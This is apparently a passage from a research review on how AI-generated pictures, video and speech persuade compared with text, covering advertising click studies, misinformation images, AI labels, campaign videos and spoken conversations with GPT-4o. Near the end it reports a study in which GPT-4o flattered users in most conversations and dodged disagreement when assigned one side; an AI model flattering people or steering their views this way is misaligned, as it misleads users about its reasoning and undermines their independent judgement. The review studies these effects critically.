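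The "up to 50%" figure describes the best result rather than the average. According to Technical University of Munich's *The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (2024), it compares one AI-generated banner with one professional stock photograph. The best performer in a test like this also tends to look better than it is. Suppose an advertiser tests ten equally good banners, shows each one 17,000 times, and 0.7% of viewers click. Each banner should get about 119 clicks, but chance typically moves that number by 11 in either direction, so the luckiest of the ten will finish about 14% above the average. Chance probably inflates the 50% gap but is too small to explain all of it.

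Image generators let advertisers choose from many more pictures than they could afford to commission. An image from DALL-E 3 cost $0.04, compared with about $100 for one from a freelance designer. For the price of one commissioned image, a campaign could generate about 2,500, test a few dozen and keep the one that attracted the most clicks.

In a much larger study, *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens on average, using records from Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023, Taboola gave its advertisers a free tool that generated pictures with the model Stable Diffusion 2. The records cover 73 days, 16.4 billion impressions and 116 million clicks, but advertisers used the tool for only about 3% of their images after its launch, so the main comparison uses a much smaller set of 4,633 advertisements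 from 202 advertisers, with about 370 million impressions.

Researchers studied sibling advertisements, which the same advertiser had launched on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product, some with an AI-generated picture and some with a human-made one. People clicked on 0.76% of the impressions with AI pictures and 0.65% of those with human-made pictures, a rate 17% higher for AI. But this difference mixes campaigns that attracted very different numbers of clicks. When the researchers compared siblings only with each other and accounted for other features of the advertisements, the AI pictures got about 4% fewer clicks. The margin of error runs from 13% fewer to 6% more, so the two kinds of picture performed about equally.

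The researchers then asked five people to judge each picture, without telling them its origin. These raters took almost half of the AI pictures for human-made and a quarter of the human-made pictures for AI. Click-through rates differed according to both the real origin of a picture and its apparent origin:

| Who made the picture | Did not look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
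| Human | 0.67% | 0.55% |

The sibling comparison gave a similar pattern. Among pictures that raters judged definitely human-made, the AI-generated ones got about a third more clicks. That lead disappeared around the point where raters were unsure, and among pictures that looked definitely AI-made, the AI-generated ones got about a fifth fewer clicks.

Exner and colleagues interpret this as aversion to AI, but they didn't randomise how artificial a picture looked. Human-made pictures also did worse if they looked AI-made, and raters associated AI with intense colours and displayed text. People may therefore have avoided garish or cluttered pictures, whoever made them. The penalty was larger for pictures that really came from AI, which fits the researchers' explanation better, but it could also be due to flaws in those pictures that the raters noticed and the researchers didn't measure.

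Exner and colleagues issued a revised version on 30 December 2025, with a new subtitle and a fifth author. In slides from February 2026, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) still report that AI pictures match human-made ones on average and beat them only when they do not look AI-made. In the January 2025 version, people judged more aesthetic pictures to be human-made, but the abstract of a talk on the study by Netzer (2026) lists aesthetic appeal as a sign of AI. The main result therefore seems more reliable than the list of visual clues. Stable Diffusion 2 is several generations old, and the average could shift in AI's favour if newer models produce fewer artificial-looking pictures, although according to the slides, pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

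### Disclosure and a field test on Google

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose studied whether AI should create whole advertisements or improve ones designed by people. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) gives their main results from a laboratory experiment and a field test. Advertisements created entirely by AI had click-through rates up to 19% higher than those made by human experts. Advertisements that AI had only modified, for example by changing the background, brought no significant improvement.

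The researchers attribute the difference to how much freedom the model had. A model working from scratch can produce a composition, colours and perspective that suit one another, and viewers found the results easier to take in and more emotionally engaging. A new background behind an old product often looked less realistic, which made people less keen to buy. Letting AI design the packaging as well increased the effect, but this complicates the comparison because those advertisements changed the product's appearance as well as the picture.

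Telling people that AI was involved in an advertisement reduced its effectiveness by up to 31.5%, but accounts of the study differ on what this figure compares. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, labelled AI advertisements in the field test, which ran on Google's network of websites and apps, got 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human ones. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes the figure only as the fall that disclosure caused. If the best unlabelled AI advertisements had a 19% lead over human ones, The Decoder's account implies that the label reduced their clicks by about 42%. If the 31.5% fall is instead measured from those unlabelled AI advertisements, the labelled ones got about 18% fewer clicks than the human ones.

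Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* reports 105,999 impressions for this field test, which makes it much smaller than the Taboola data. *Research: AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about quality. In that more recent study of 3,000 US consumers, AI advertisements did worse even though people could not tell them from human work. Such conflicts are to be expected, because AI and human designers both produce good and bad pictures. Exner and colleagues point out that a test of any one pair can favour either side, so they looked at thousands of advertisements. Their finding of rough equality therefore deserves the most weight.

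### What a click leaves out

Even the raw 17% lead in the Taboola data amounts to only about one extra click per 1,000 impressions. More than 990 of those impressions led to no click, and the data don't show what those viewers thought. The clicks may reflect only curiosity, as with the sibling advertisements captioned "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!"

Purchases would be better evidence of influence. In campaigns aimed at sales, Exner and colleagues compared the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other goal and found no significant difference between AI and human-made pictures. They estimated that AI pictures did about 18% better, but the margin of error ran from 5% worse to 46% better, so this is only weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

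Advertising platforms also choose who sees each advertisement. If a platform's algorithm shows the AI version to people who click more, the AI picture will seem more effective than it is. Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Taboola displayed the two kinds of picture, but they acknowledge that their result may combine the effects of the picture and the targeting.

A more important limit for comparing modalities is that these studies all test one picture against another, and none of the field comparisons includes the same advertisement without a picture. They show that AI can do a designer's job at a tiny fraction of the cost, but they don't show how much influence a picture adds to words.

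### Pictures beside the news

Experiments on news and politics measure beliefs and choices more directly. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated images and 20 true ones with real photographs, covering animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and later how much they believed the headline. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more.

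These are correlations, and the experiment had no group that saw the headlines alone. The researchers wrote each false headline to match its image, so plausible images came with plausible headlines, which people might have believed without any picture. Participants rated realism before they saw the headline, so the headline can't have influenced that rating. But they rated evidence afterwards, and those who already found the story likely may have given higher ratings.

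*Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages*, a German-language study, found no such pattern. Its two preregistered experiments with 890 people tested posts from fictional campaigning organisations with real photographs or AI images. The experiments varied how much the image seemed to document, but this made no difference to people's reactions. Guo and colleagues asked about belief in a reported event, while the German-language study measured reactions to a political message. Evidence may matter more for a claim that a volcano has erupted than for an appeal to support a cause.

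Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, found that people judged images they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated. A false picture may therefore gain credibility just by circulating widely.

The best-controlled test of an AI-generated news picture found almost no average effect on newsletter sign-ups. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 UK adults read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original agency photograph, and others saw a near-identical scene made with DALL-E. Half of each group also saw a line giving the picture's source. Participants could then sign up for the site's weekly newsletter. The sign-up rate was 36.5% among those who saw the photograph without a credit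 and between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other three groups. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Participants could hardly tell the real photograph from the AI image. Without a source line, 47.2% said the photograph was AI-generated, and 45.8% said the AI image was. Adena and colleagues nevertheless report that the AI image raised sign-ups by about 10 percentage points among people who misidentified the origin, and lowered them by about as much among those who identified it correctly.

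Both halves of that split reflect the same gap. The people who were wrong had taken the AI image for a photograph or the photograph for AI. Among both them and the people who were right, those who thought the picture was real signed up about 10 points more often than those who thought it was AI, whichever picture they saw. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief drives behaviour, but they asked about the picture after the sign-up decision and did not randomise what people believed. Readers who distrust the media may be both more likely to suspect AI and less likely to want a newsletter, in which case the picture did not cause the gap. The labelled AI image is more informative because the researchers assigned it at random, and it did not significantly reduce sign-ups.

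### Candidates and arguments

In an experiment for *Machine Influence*, an undergraduate thesis at Brandeis University, Jain (2026) showed 868 US adults pairs of campaign flyers for candidates in an imaginary state primary and asked which candidate they would choose. ChatGPT had generated half of the flyers, and people had designed the rest. AI flyers raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 6.7 percentage points (margin of error 3.9 to 9.6), a larger effect than that of the candidate's race or gender.

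The flyers made people more hopeful and less worried but did not seem more authentic, and participants who suspected AI still responded to them. The effect was 10.5 points among people with a strong interest in politics and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points among the less interested. If knowledge protected voters, the effect should have been smaller among those with a strong interest.

A real campaign could not expect to gain 6.7 points this way. The candidates were invented, and a primary removes the party label that decides most real votes, so unusually little else could influence voters. The study also compared entire flyers, so the advantage might come from the layout or wording as much as from any picture. Like the advertising studies, it compared AI with human designers.

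Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments*, tested whether images make written arguments on five controversial topics more persuasive. They generated arguments in two rhetorical styles and made images specifically for them. One group of people picked the best image for each argument, and a second group compared the arguments with and without that image. The results suggest that an image may make an argument more persuasive, but the effect varied by topic.

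That cautious finding is about how persuasive the arguments seemed. It does not show that a picture would add to the roughly 7 points by which a 200-word written message shifted opinion in the large UK study. Pictures also do not always make false stories more credible. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested disinformation about the disappearance of flight MH370, and people found it about as credible in text as with AI-generated visuals or video.

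### Labels on political pictures

Advertisers lose clicks when they disclose AI, but in politics labels are meant to stop people believing something false. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested labels on political news posts in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some posts carried labels, people thought the unlabelled ones were more authentic. In *It Works When It Works*, by contrast, labels changed people's beliefs about how political images were made, but not whether they believed the content or intended to engage with it.

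Labels may have such uneven effects because readers who see "AI-generated" still have to guess whether the claim is false. A true story can carry an AI illustration, and a false one can carry a real photograph. Guo and colleagues instead told participants that a headline was false, and average belief fell from 4.14 to 2.13 out of 10. Corrections worked about equally well whether or not the image had been convincing. However, the researchers asked participants to answer based on the corrections they had just read, so some of the drop probably reflects memory of the correction rather than persuasion.

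Weikmann and colleagues tested corrections to false AI-generated images about climate change and immigration in an experiment with 1,018 Dutch participants. Each correction said that the post was misleading and attributed this judgment to an AI detection system, fact-checkers or other users. Overall, no source worked significantly better than another, and the researchers describe the effect of labelling as limited. However, notes from other users worked best for the immigration images, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views, possibly because such people trust ordinary users more than journalists.

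In the German-language experiments, labels helped people recognise AI images, but they could also make the message and its sender less credible to people far from the political centre. This gives parties a reason not to label their AI images. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that most of the AI-generated content that parties uploaded in the 2026 French municipal elections had no label, even when it contained an invisible watermark that platforms could have detected.

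## Video compared with text

Most tests of AI-generated pictures compare one picture with another, so they show little about what a picture adds to words. Researchers have, however, compared video directly with text. The largest of these tests took place in spring 2021, before AI could produce convincing footage from a written description, and it provides a baseline for judging AI-generated video.

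### Believing a clip and agreeing with it

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 professionally produced political advertisements on subjects such as climate change, healthcare and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19, some political and some practical, such as a demonstration of handwashing. For each of three or four topics, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcripts repeated every spoken word and described the main visual details, so viewers and readers got almost the same information.

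The researchers then measured belief and agreement separately. For example, after a clip in which Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college, they asked participants whether Sanders had really said this and whether they agreed with it.

The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 is 3 points.

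| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it, video over text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video over text | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the message, text over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video's advantage over text was about three times as large for belief that the event happened as for agreement with the message. If one viewer and one reader were picked at random, the viewer would be more confident that the event happened about 57% of the time and would agree more with the message about 52% of the time. If video and text had the same effect, both figures would be 50%. The pattern hardly varied with age, party or political knowledge. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that people find video easier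 to take in than text, and that information that is easy to take in feels true.

Video's advantage over text in producing agreement is small, but so is the effect of the text itself. Adding the two, video's total effect is about 0.15 for the advertisements and 0.25 for the COVID-19 clips, roughly double the effect of the transcripts. However, a transcript is a dull way to make a case in writing, and the researchers think a proper article might have narrowed the gap.

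*Analyzing pathways to persuasion* (Zimmerman, 2023) reports a follow-up in which Wittenberg tested more than 2,000 Americans and found that video and text changed their policy opinions equally well, both immediately and several days later, though both effects faded slightly in between. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. With 1,000 people in each group and one answer from each person, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations, so an experiment of that size could easily miss an advantage of 0.08.

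### Longer text closes the gap

AI has since made it cheap to produce videos of events that never happened, which appeals to international relations scholars. They often test public opinion with a vignette, a short written description of an imaginary situation, and a realistic video might feel less artificial. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone and a short vignette. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences. All three longer versions beat the vignette on every measure except attentiveness.

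If the experiment had included only the video and the vignette, the video would have looked much more persuasive, even though a longer text did just as well. Any comparison of a detailed video with a brief text has this problem. Text with images also did well, which suggests that still pictures may help, but its lead over the video was too small to show this on its own.

Video had an advantage over text for one of the two false stories in a disinformation experiment by Hameleers and van der Meer. In December 2023, they showed 982 US adults invented news articles as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with real footage presented out of context. One article claimed that a missile had struck the missing flight MH370, and the other that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had agreed a peace deal. For MH370, all three formats were about equally credible. For the peace deal, people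 found the video version more credible than the text and were more willing to engage with it. The AI image had a smaller advantage or none.

One likely reason is that there are many genuine clips of the two presidents, but none of a missile hitting the aircraft. If that is the reason, AI video could matter most where no real footage exists, although this experiment didn't test that. The formats produced similar emotions on both issues, so the more credible video doesn't seem to have worked by upsetting people. Fact-checks reduced credibility about equally in every format.

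The outcome measured here was credibility, and video had already done well on that in 2021. But a video can still influence viewers who doubt it. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants rated a deepfake of a politician as not very credible, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician.

Outside politics, the systematic review *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos* also found inconclusive results overall. Some of the reviewed studies reported stronger effects on people who were sceptical at first, perhaps because the other viewers already agreed.

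### When seeing the speaker does harm

The extra detail in a video can also count against the speaker. Video shows a candidate's clothes, kitchen and manner of speaking, which a written message would hide, and voters use such details to judge whether someone is fit for office. *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?* (Sui, 2026) tested the common advice that politicians should film themselves the way social media influencers do. In theory, a casual, intimate style creates a parasocial bond, a one-sided sense of closeness to someone the viewer has never met.

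Testing this with real candidates is difficult, because those who film in their kitchens also differ from other candidates in age, looks and opinions. Sui used AI to hold the candidate's face, voice and message constant. The two experiments varied only the visual style of the video and whether the candidate spoke to viewers in the familiar way influencers do. Neither change made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

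Sui also analysed 16,572 Instagram videos from the accounts of 200 state legislative candidates. Informal visuals were common and predicted more engagement, so a campaign that optimised for engagement would move towards a style that made its candidate look less capable.

The experiments show that style can matter when the words stay the same, and that making a video more personal can backfire. They had no text version, so they can't show whether candidates would do better to avoid video. A campaign could use the same technique to generate many versions of its candidate and test which one voters prefer. That might remove some of the disadvantages of appearing on video, but the campaign would have to measure opinions instead of clicks.

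### Campaign videos against written chatbots

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, report that written conversations with current AI models persuade people better than standard campaign video advertisements. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds and showed a person making the case. The two experiments had 19,145 participants in total.

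The fairest comparison is on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The advertisement raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. For the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen and colleagues borrowed a figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, which tested newer models in November 2025, had no advertisement, so the direct comparison covers only one issue and part of the sample.

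Even in that comparison, the video and the chatbots differed in several ways. The chatbots could respond to what participants said, and they typically wrote 614 words, while a one-minute advertisement has room for about 160 at a normal narration speed. A participant would need about four minutes to read the chatbot's messages and write replies at typical reading and typing speeds. The video had two thirds of the chatbots' effect on views about immigration in a minute or less, so it may have been more efficient per minute of the viewer's time.

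Chen and colleagues also found no overall benefit from telling models to use information, although the same instruction had made models more persuasive in the large UK study of text conversations. The instruction helped Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok 4, but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their state representative, but the chatbots may have done this mainly when people were already being persuaded, so the urging may not have caused the larger changes. If the number of facts matters less than the UK study suggested, having room for fewer facts is less of a disadvantage for video.

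### Why moving pictures add so little

One possible explanation is that pictures and words serve different functions and compete for attention. Ciccarone (2025), in *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words*, tested this with television coverage of a court hearing on a Texas immigration law. To measure the effects of pictures and words separately, Ciccarone paired pictures from either Fox News, which leans Republican, or MSNBC, which leans Democratic, with narration from either channel. An AI voice generator read all the narration in the same voices, and each combination came in 30-second and two-minute versions.

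The Republican pictures made viewers more fearful, angry and disgusted and less sympathetic to immigrants, even in the short clips, but the pictures did not change opinions on immigration policy at either length. Republican narration did make opinions more restrictive, particularly among Democrats, but only in the two-minute clips. Viewers could recognise the slant of the words when they judged the words alone, but they relied mostly on the pictures when they judged the broadcast as a whole.

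In the short clips, Republican pictures also made people less likely to donate to a charity that supports immigrants, even though their policy opinions had not changed. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that the conversations that changed opinions most did not gain the most petition signatures. An experiment that measures only policy opinions could therefore miss some effects of pictures. The donation result still needs to be replicated, because it comes from coverage of a single event and did not clearly appear in the longer clips.

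Ciccarone also measured how quickly pictures convey political slant, using a model trained on more than 15,000 televised political advertisements to predict the sponsor's party from either the images or the words. When the model was applied to news videos, the first image provided as much information about slant as 15 seconds of narration, or about 40 words. But a viewer who recognizes a video's slant within a second has not yet heard a reason to agree with it, and a viewer who opposes that side may stop listening.

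Pace may also matter. If the resident in the road-charge example reads a surprising figure for bus speeds, she can stop and compare it with the previous sentence, but in a video the speaker keeps going. This could make video less persuasive, because she misses part of the argument, or more persuasive, because she has less time to think of objections. None of these experiments varied pace separately. A researcher could do so by showing text at the speed of speech, or by letting only some viewers pause and rewind a video.

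A simpler reason is that many arguments don't depend on whether viewers believe the footage. Someone who reads that Sanders wants free college has little reason to doubt it, and proof that he said so is not a reason to agree with him. Footage should matter more when the argument depends on whether an event happened, as with a secret recording of a mayor admitting that a road charge will pay for new offices. Wittenberg and colleagues used only genuine clips, mostly of people making their case openly, so they may have underestimated how persuasive video is in such cases.

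### When viewers can scroll past

Nearly all these experiments use forced exposure: participants are paid to watch or read whatever the researchers assign. In 2021, participants also had to prove that they could see and hear a test clip. In the first experiment, only 4,629 of the 7,982 people who agreed to take part passed the technical checks. Forced exposure is a sensible way to compare how two messages affect people who pay attention to them, but it removes any advantage video has in getting their attention.

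That advantage could matter more than the difference in persuasiveness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 residents come across a post about the road charge. As text, it gets 300 readers and moves each of them 5 points on average. As a video, it gets 900 viewers and moves each of them 6 points. A forced-exposure experiment would find that video is 20% more persuasive. But across all 10,000 residents, the average shift is 0.15 points for the text and 0.54 for the video, which is 3.6 times as much. David Rand and Ben Tappin, two of the researchers behind the 2021 experiments, made the point in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may reach many more people even if it persuades each of them only slightly better.

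It is less clear whether people prefer video to text. In a doctoral thesis, Wittenberg (2023) found that political videos attracted more interest on Facebook than news articles. But when people in an experiment chose which political content to view and share, they did not consistently prefer video. The difference on Facebook may therefore be partly due to who makes the videos, what they are about and how the platform promotes them.

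An advertising experiment on WhatsApp gives better evidence, because it assigned the format at random and left people free to ignore the message. Kapoor and Kumar (2025, *Frontiers*) ran the experiment with an Indian company that sells eco-friendly household products. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), 21,328 existing customers each received one of three advertisements. The first was a video in which an AI avatar of the company's brand ambassador delivered a message based on the customer's past purchases. For example, it might greet a buyer of dishwashing liquid by name and suggest another cleaning product. The second was an image with text, also based on past purchases, and the third was a video that was the same for everyone.

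The personalised video's click-through rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's. The generic video therefore attracted more clicks than the personalised image, by about 2.9 points. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* gives the gains as 9.4% and 6.5%, which would make them much smaller, but the original paper's abstract confirms that they are percentage points.

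This is far larger than any difference between pictures in the Taboola data, where fewer than 1% of impressions led to a click. But the recipients already knew the company, and each received only one advertisement. Hearing a spokesperson say your name is novel at first but may become irritating with repetition.

Personalised video has also become cheap enough that a campaign that could once afford one video for everybody can now make a different one for each voter. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy roughly estimates that hiring a celebrity and building the avatar costs $120,000, and that each video then costs about $1. That works out at $13 per video for 10,000 customers and $2.20 for 100,000, compared with about $120 each if the celebrity recorded every message.

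For opinions, the closest thing to a test in real feeds is a field experiment during the 2024 US election. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive video creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. The creators were human, and some posted mostly about politics while others rarely mentioned it. Another group received text messages and emails with similar political content every two weeks.

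Recommendations alone only modestly changed what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could also earn $20 for answering each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Their policy opinions and political outlook moved left by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, generally a larger effect than that of the texts and emails. In January, the share of their donations going to liberal causes was also about 10 percentage points higher. They were no more likely to vote or protest.

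These effects are close in size to those Wittenberg and colleagues measured for a single video compared with nothing. But Wittenberg and colleagues questioned people immediately after the video, whereas Chmel and colleagues used separate surveys, amid an election campaign's other messages. Followers of the mostly non-political creators changed their policy opinions at least as much as followers of the political ones, despite seeing far fewer political videos. Followers of the mostly non-political creators also considered their creators more informative and trustworthy.

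The advantage over texts and emails therefore can't be credited to video alone. Participants spent much longer with the creators, who had months to win their trust, while the written messages came from a sender they had no reason to care about. A writer whose newsletter they had enjoyed for five months might have done as well. Sui's candidates, by contrast, tried to seem close to people who saw them only once, in a survey. Trust of this kind may take repeated contact.

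Even this experiment didn't fully reproduce an ordinary feed, because participants were paid to keep up with the creators. Chmel and colleagues suspect that the effects would be larger among people who follow creators by choice, who probably feel a stronger bond with them. But these people may also already agree with the creators, which would leave less room for their views to change. Participants who followed entirely non-political creators became slightly more conservative, probably because they spent more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there. The other content in a feed can therefore matter as much as the videos a researcher adds to it.

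## Spoken conversation and talking avatars

Unlike the creators, candidates and spokespeople in those videos, a telephone agent or live avatar can respond to what a person says. It combines a voice, and sometimes a face, with the back-and-forth that made written chatbots more persuasive than a single message in the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Testing whether the voice makes the conversation more persuasive requires having the same system talk with one group and type with another, and such experiments are rare.

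### What a speech-to-speech model changes

A text chatbot with a synthetic voice has to transcribe the user's words and read out a written reply. A speech-to-speech model skips both steps, so it can answer faster. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, and in as little as 232, which is about how long people take to answer one another. A longer pause would remind the resident in the road-charge example that she is talking to a machine, and would give her time to think of objections. Quick replies might therefore make a system more persuasive.

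Control over prosody could help too, because a speaker can stress the most important figure or sound sorry about the cost to drivers. Ordinary speech programs can also put feeling into a sentence, but they work only from the written reply. If the resident says "fine" in a flat voice, a transcript shows agreement, whereas a speech-to-speech model also receives the tone and may respond to the reluctance in it. Outside testers who worked with OpenAI got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud, and they worried that such claims would be more persuasive if the model spoke with emotion. OpenAI also blocked erotic and violent speech because it might affect people more than the same words in text, though neither this concern nor the testers' was based on a measured effect.

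GPT-Live can also handle interruptions because it listens while it speaks, as Hamada and Gu note in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026). The resident can break in with a question about disabled drivers and get an answer while the objection is fresh, but she can also cut the system off in the middle of its best argument. OpenAI noted in 2024 that its models let users take over at any moment, which would be abnormal between people. Interruption may therefore favour the listener more than the persuader.

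An AI system also loses its advantage in how much it can say when it speaks, because speech conveys only about 39 bits per second whoever is talking. Human persuaders gain from speech because they can talk faster than they type. In the typed contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, people could not paste text, or type while they waited for their partner's reply. In the time an elite debater took to type 54 words, someone speaking at a narrator's pace would have said about 250.

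### GPT-4o against human speakers

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's voice with human speakers as part of its safety testing in 2024. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment could not affect a close race. Participants listened to a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, either with GPT-4o or with a human. OpenAI then measured their party preferences in a hypothetical choice.

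The AI clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations. A week later, the effects had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. OpenAI compared each format with a human doing the same job, so the percentages don't show that clips persuade better than conversations. Humans may just be especially good at conversation.

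The test doesn't show how voice compares with text either. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice a low risk for persuasion and its text slightly above the threshold for medium risk, but it tested them in different ways. In the text test, participants read GPT-4o's articles or chatted with it about political topics. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, although it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. People usually change their view of a single policy more readily than their choice of party, so the voice test was probably harder.

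GPT-4o's deficit is now a poor guide to how persuasive GPT-Live is. In text, AI has gone from roughly matching professional writers to beating elite debaters, and voice systems built on newer language models have probably improved as well. At the time of the GPT-4o result, persuasion was one of four dangers that OpenAI's safety framework required it to assess, and OpenAI would have had to reduce a risk rated high before releasing a model. The persuasion tests covered text and voice but not video.

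### A spoken conversation about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary conversation rather than a contest. In the experiment, 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to hold one of these two views or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone, and they told it to keep an assigned view only if it could defend that view. People in the control group recorded a short statement of their own views, so the effects below don't come merely from talking about the subject.

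| Position given to the model | Shift compared with control | Conversations in which it offered new evidence | Conversations in which it addressed the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

All three shifts were statistically significant, including the one in the supposedly neutral condition. The model argued less directly when it had to say that feminism had gone too far. It changed the subject in 55% of those conversations, compared with 21% to 27% of the other conversations, and it addressed the reasons given by only a quarter of the users who disagreed with it.

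Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o acquired a leaning in training and argues better for positions it leans towards. They acknowledge other possible explanations. There may be fewer widely accepted arguments for the "too far" side, and people may prefer to sound favourable to feminism after discussing it. The apparent asymmetry also depends on the baseline. Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" instruction had about two and a half times the effect of the opposite one. Compared with the neutral condition, the two instructions moved opinion by similar amounts, 0.59 and 0.75 points. Telling the model which side to take therefore worked about equally well in both directions, but the starting point was not neutral.

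An AI judge looked for flattery, broadly defined as agreeing with people or softening every disagreement to spare their feelings, and found it in 98% of the neutral conversations and 87% of the others. People who were flattered felt better about the conversation and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. The evidence for that last point is weak because so few conversations lacked flattery. The margin of error is about half a point either way, which is more than the entire shift in the neutral condition.

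Participants rated the model as equally persuasive in all three conditions, although it had influenced them by quite different amounts. Researchers who only ask how convincing a voice seems could therefore miss a difference in influence.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest shift would be 9.6 points, almost the same as the 9.4 points in the large UK study of text conversations. The match is probably a coincidence, since the text study covered many other issues and its models were told to persuade. The data support Frantzi and colleagues' conclusion that the persuasive effects found in text persist in speech. But the study had no group that typed, so it can't show whether the voice made the model more or less persuasive.

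Their system also used GPT-4o to write the replies and a separate program to speak them, rather than a speech-to-speech model, although users could still interrupt. The researchers limited each reply to 125 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or somewhat under 100 words. The replies that beat the elite debaters in text were about three times as long, so an AI system evidently doesn't need replies that long to change opinions.

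### Changing only the voice

A listener can usually guess a speaker's sex and rough age before hearing any argument. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 4,300 people had telephone conversations with lifelike AI agents. The agents all had the same prompt to change the person's view on an assigned political topic, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male- or female-sounding voice. They could not have separated voice from wording so cleanly with human callers, because men and women also tend to argue differently.

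Female-sounding and male-sounding voices were equally persuasive overall. Female-sounding voices were less persuasive when used to argue positions that conflicted with stereotypes about women's views, but there was no similar drop for male-sounding voices when the positions conflicted with stereotypes about men.

An average difference of zero can therefore hide an effect that appears only for certain topics. A campaign with human callers is limited to their voices, but one with AI callers could choose a voice to suit each topic at almost no cost, and so exploit listeners' prejudices without mentioning them. The experiment shows that who seems to be speaking can matter, but it included no typed conversations, so it doesn't show what speech adds to text.

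### Voice against text

Moore, Goodman and colleagues used both formats in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as that social media is making people stupid, and rated it again after each of GPT-5's messages. Only 24 people had spoken conversations. GPT-5 shifted their ratings significantly more than those of a nine-person control group that talked with it about an unrelated topic.

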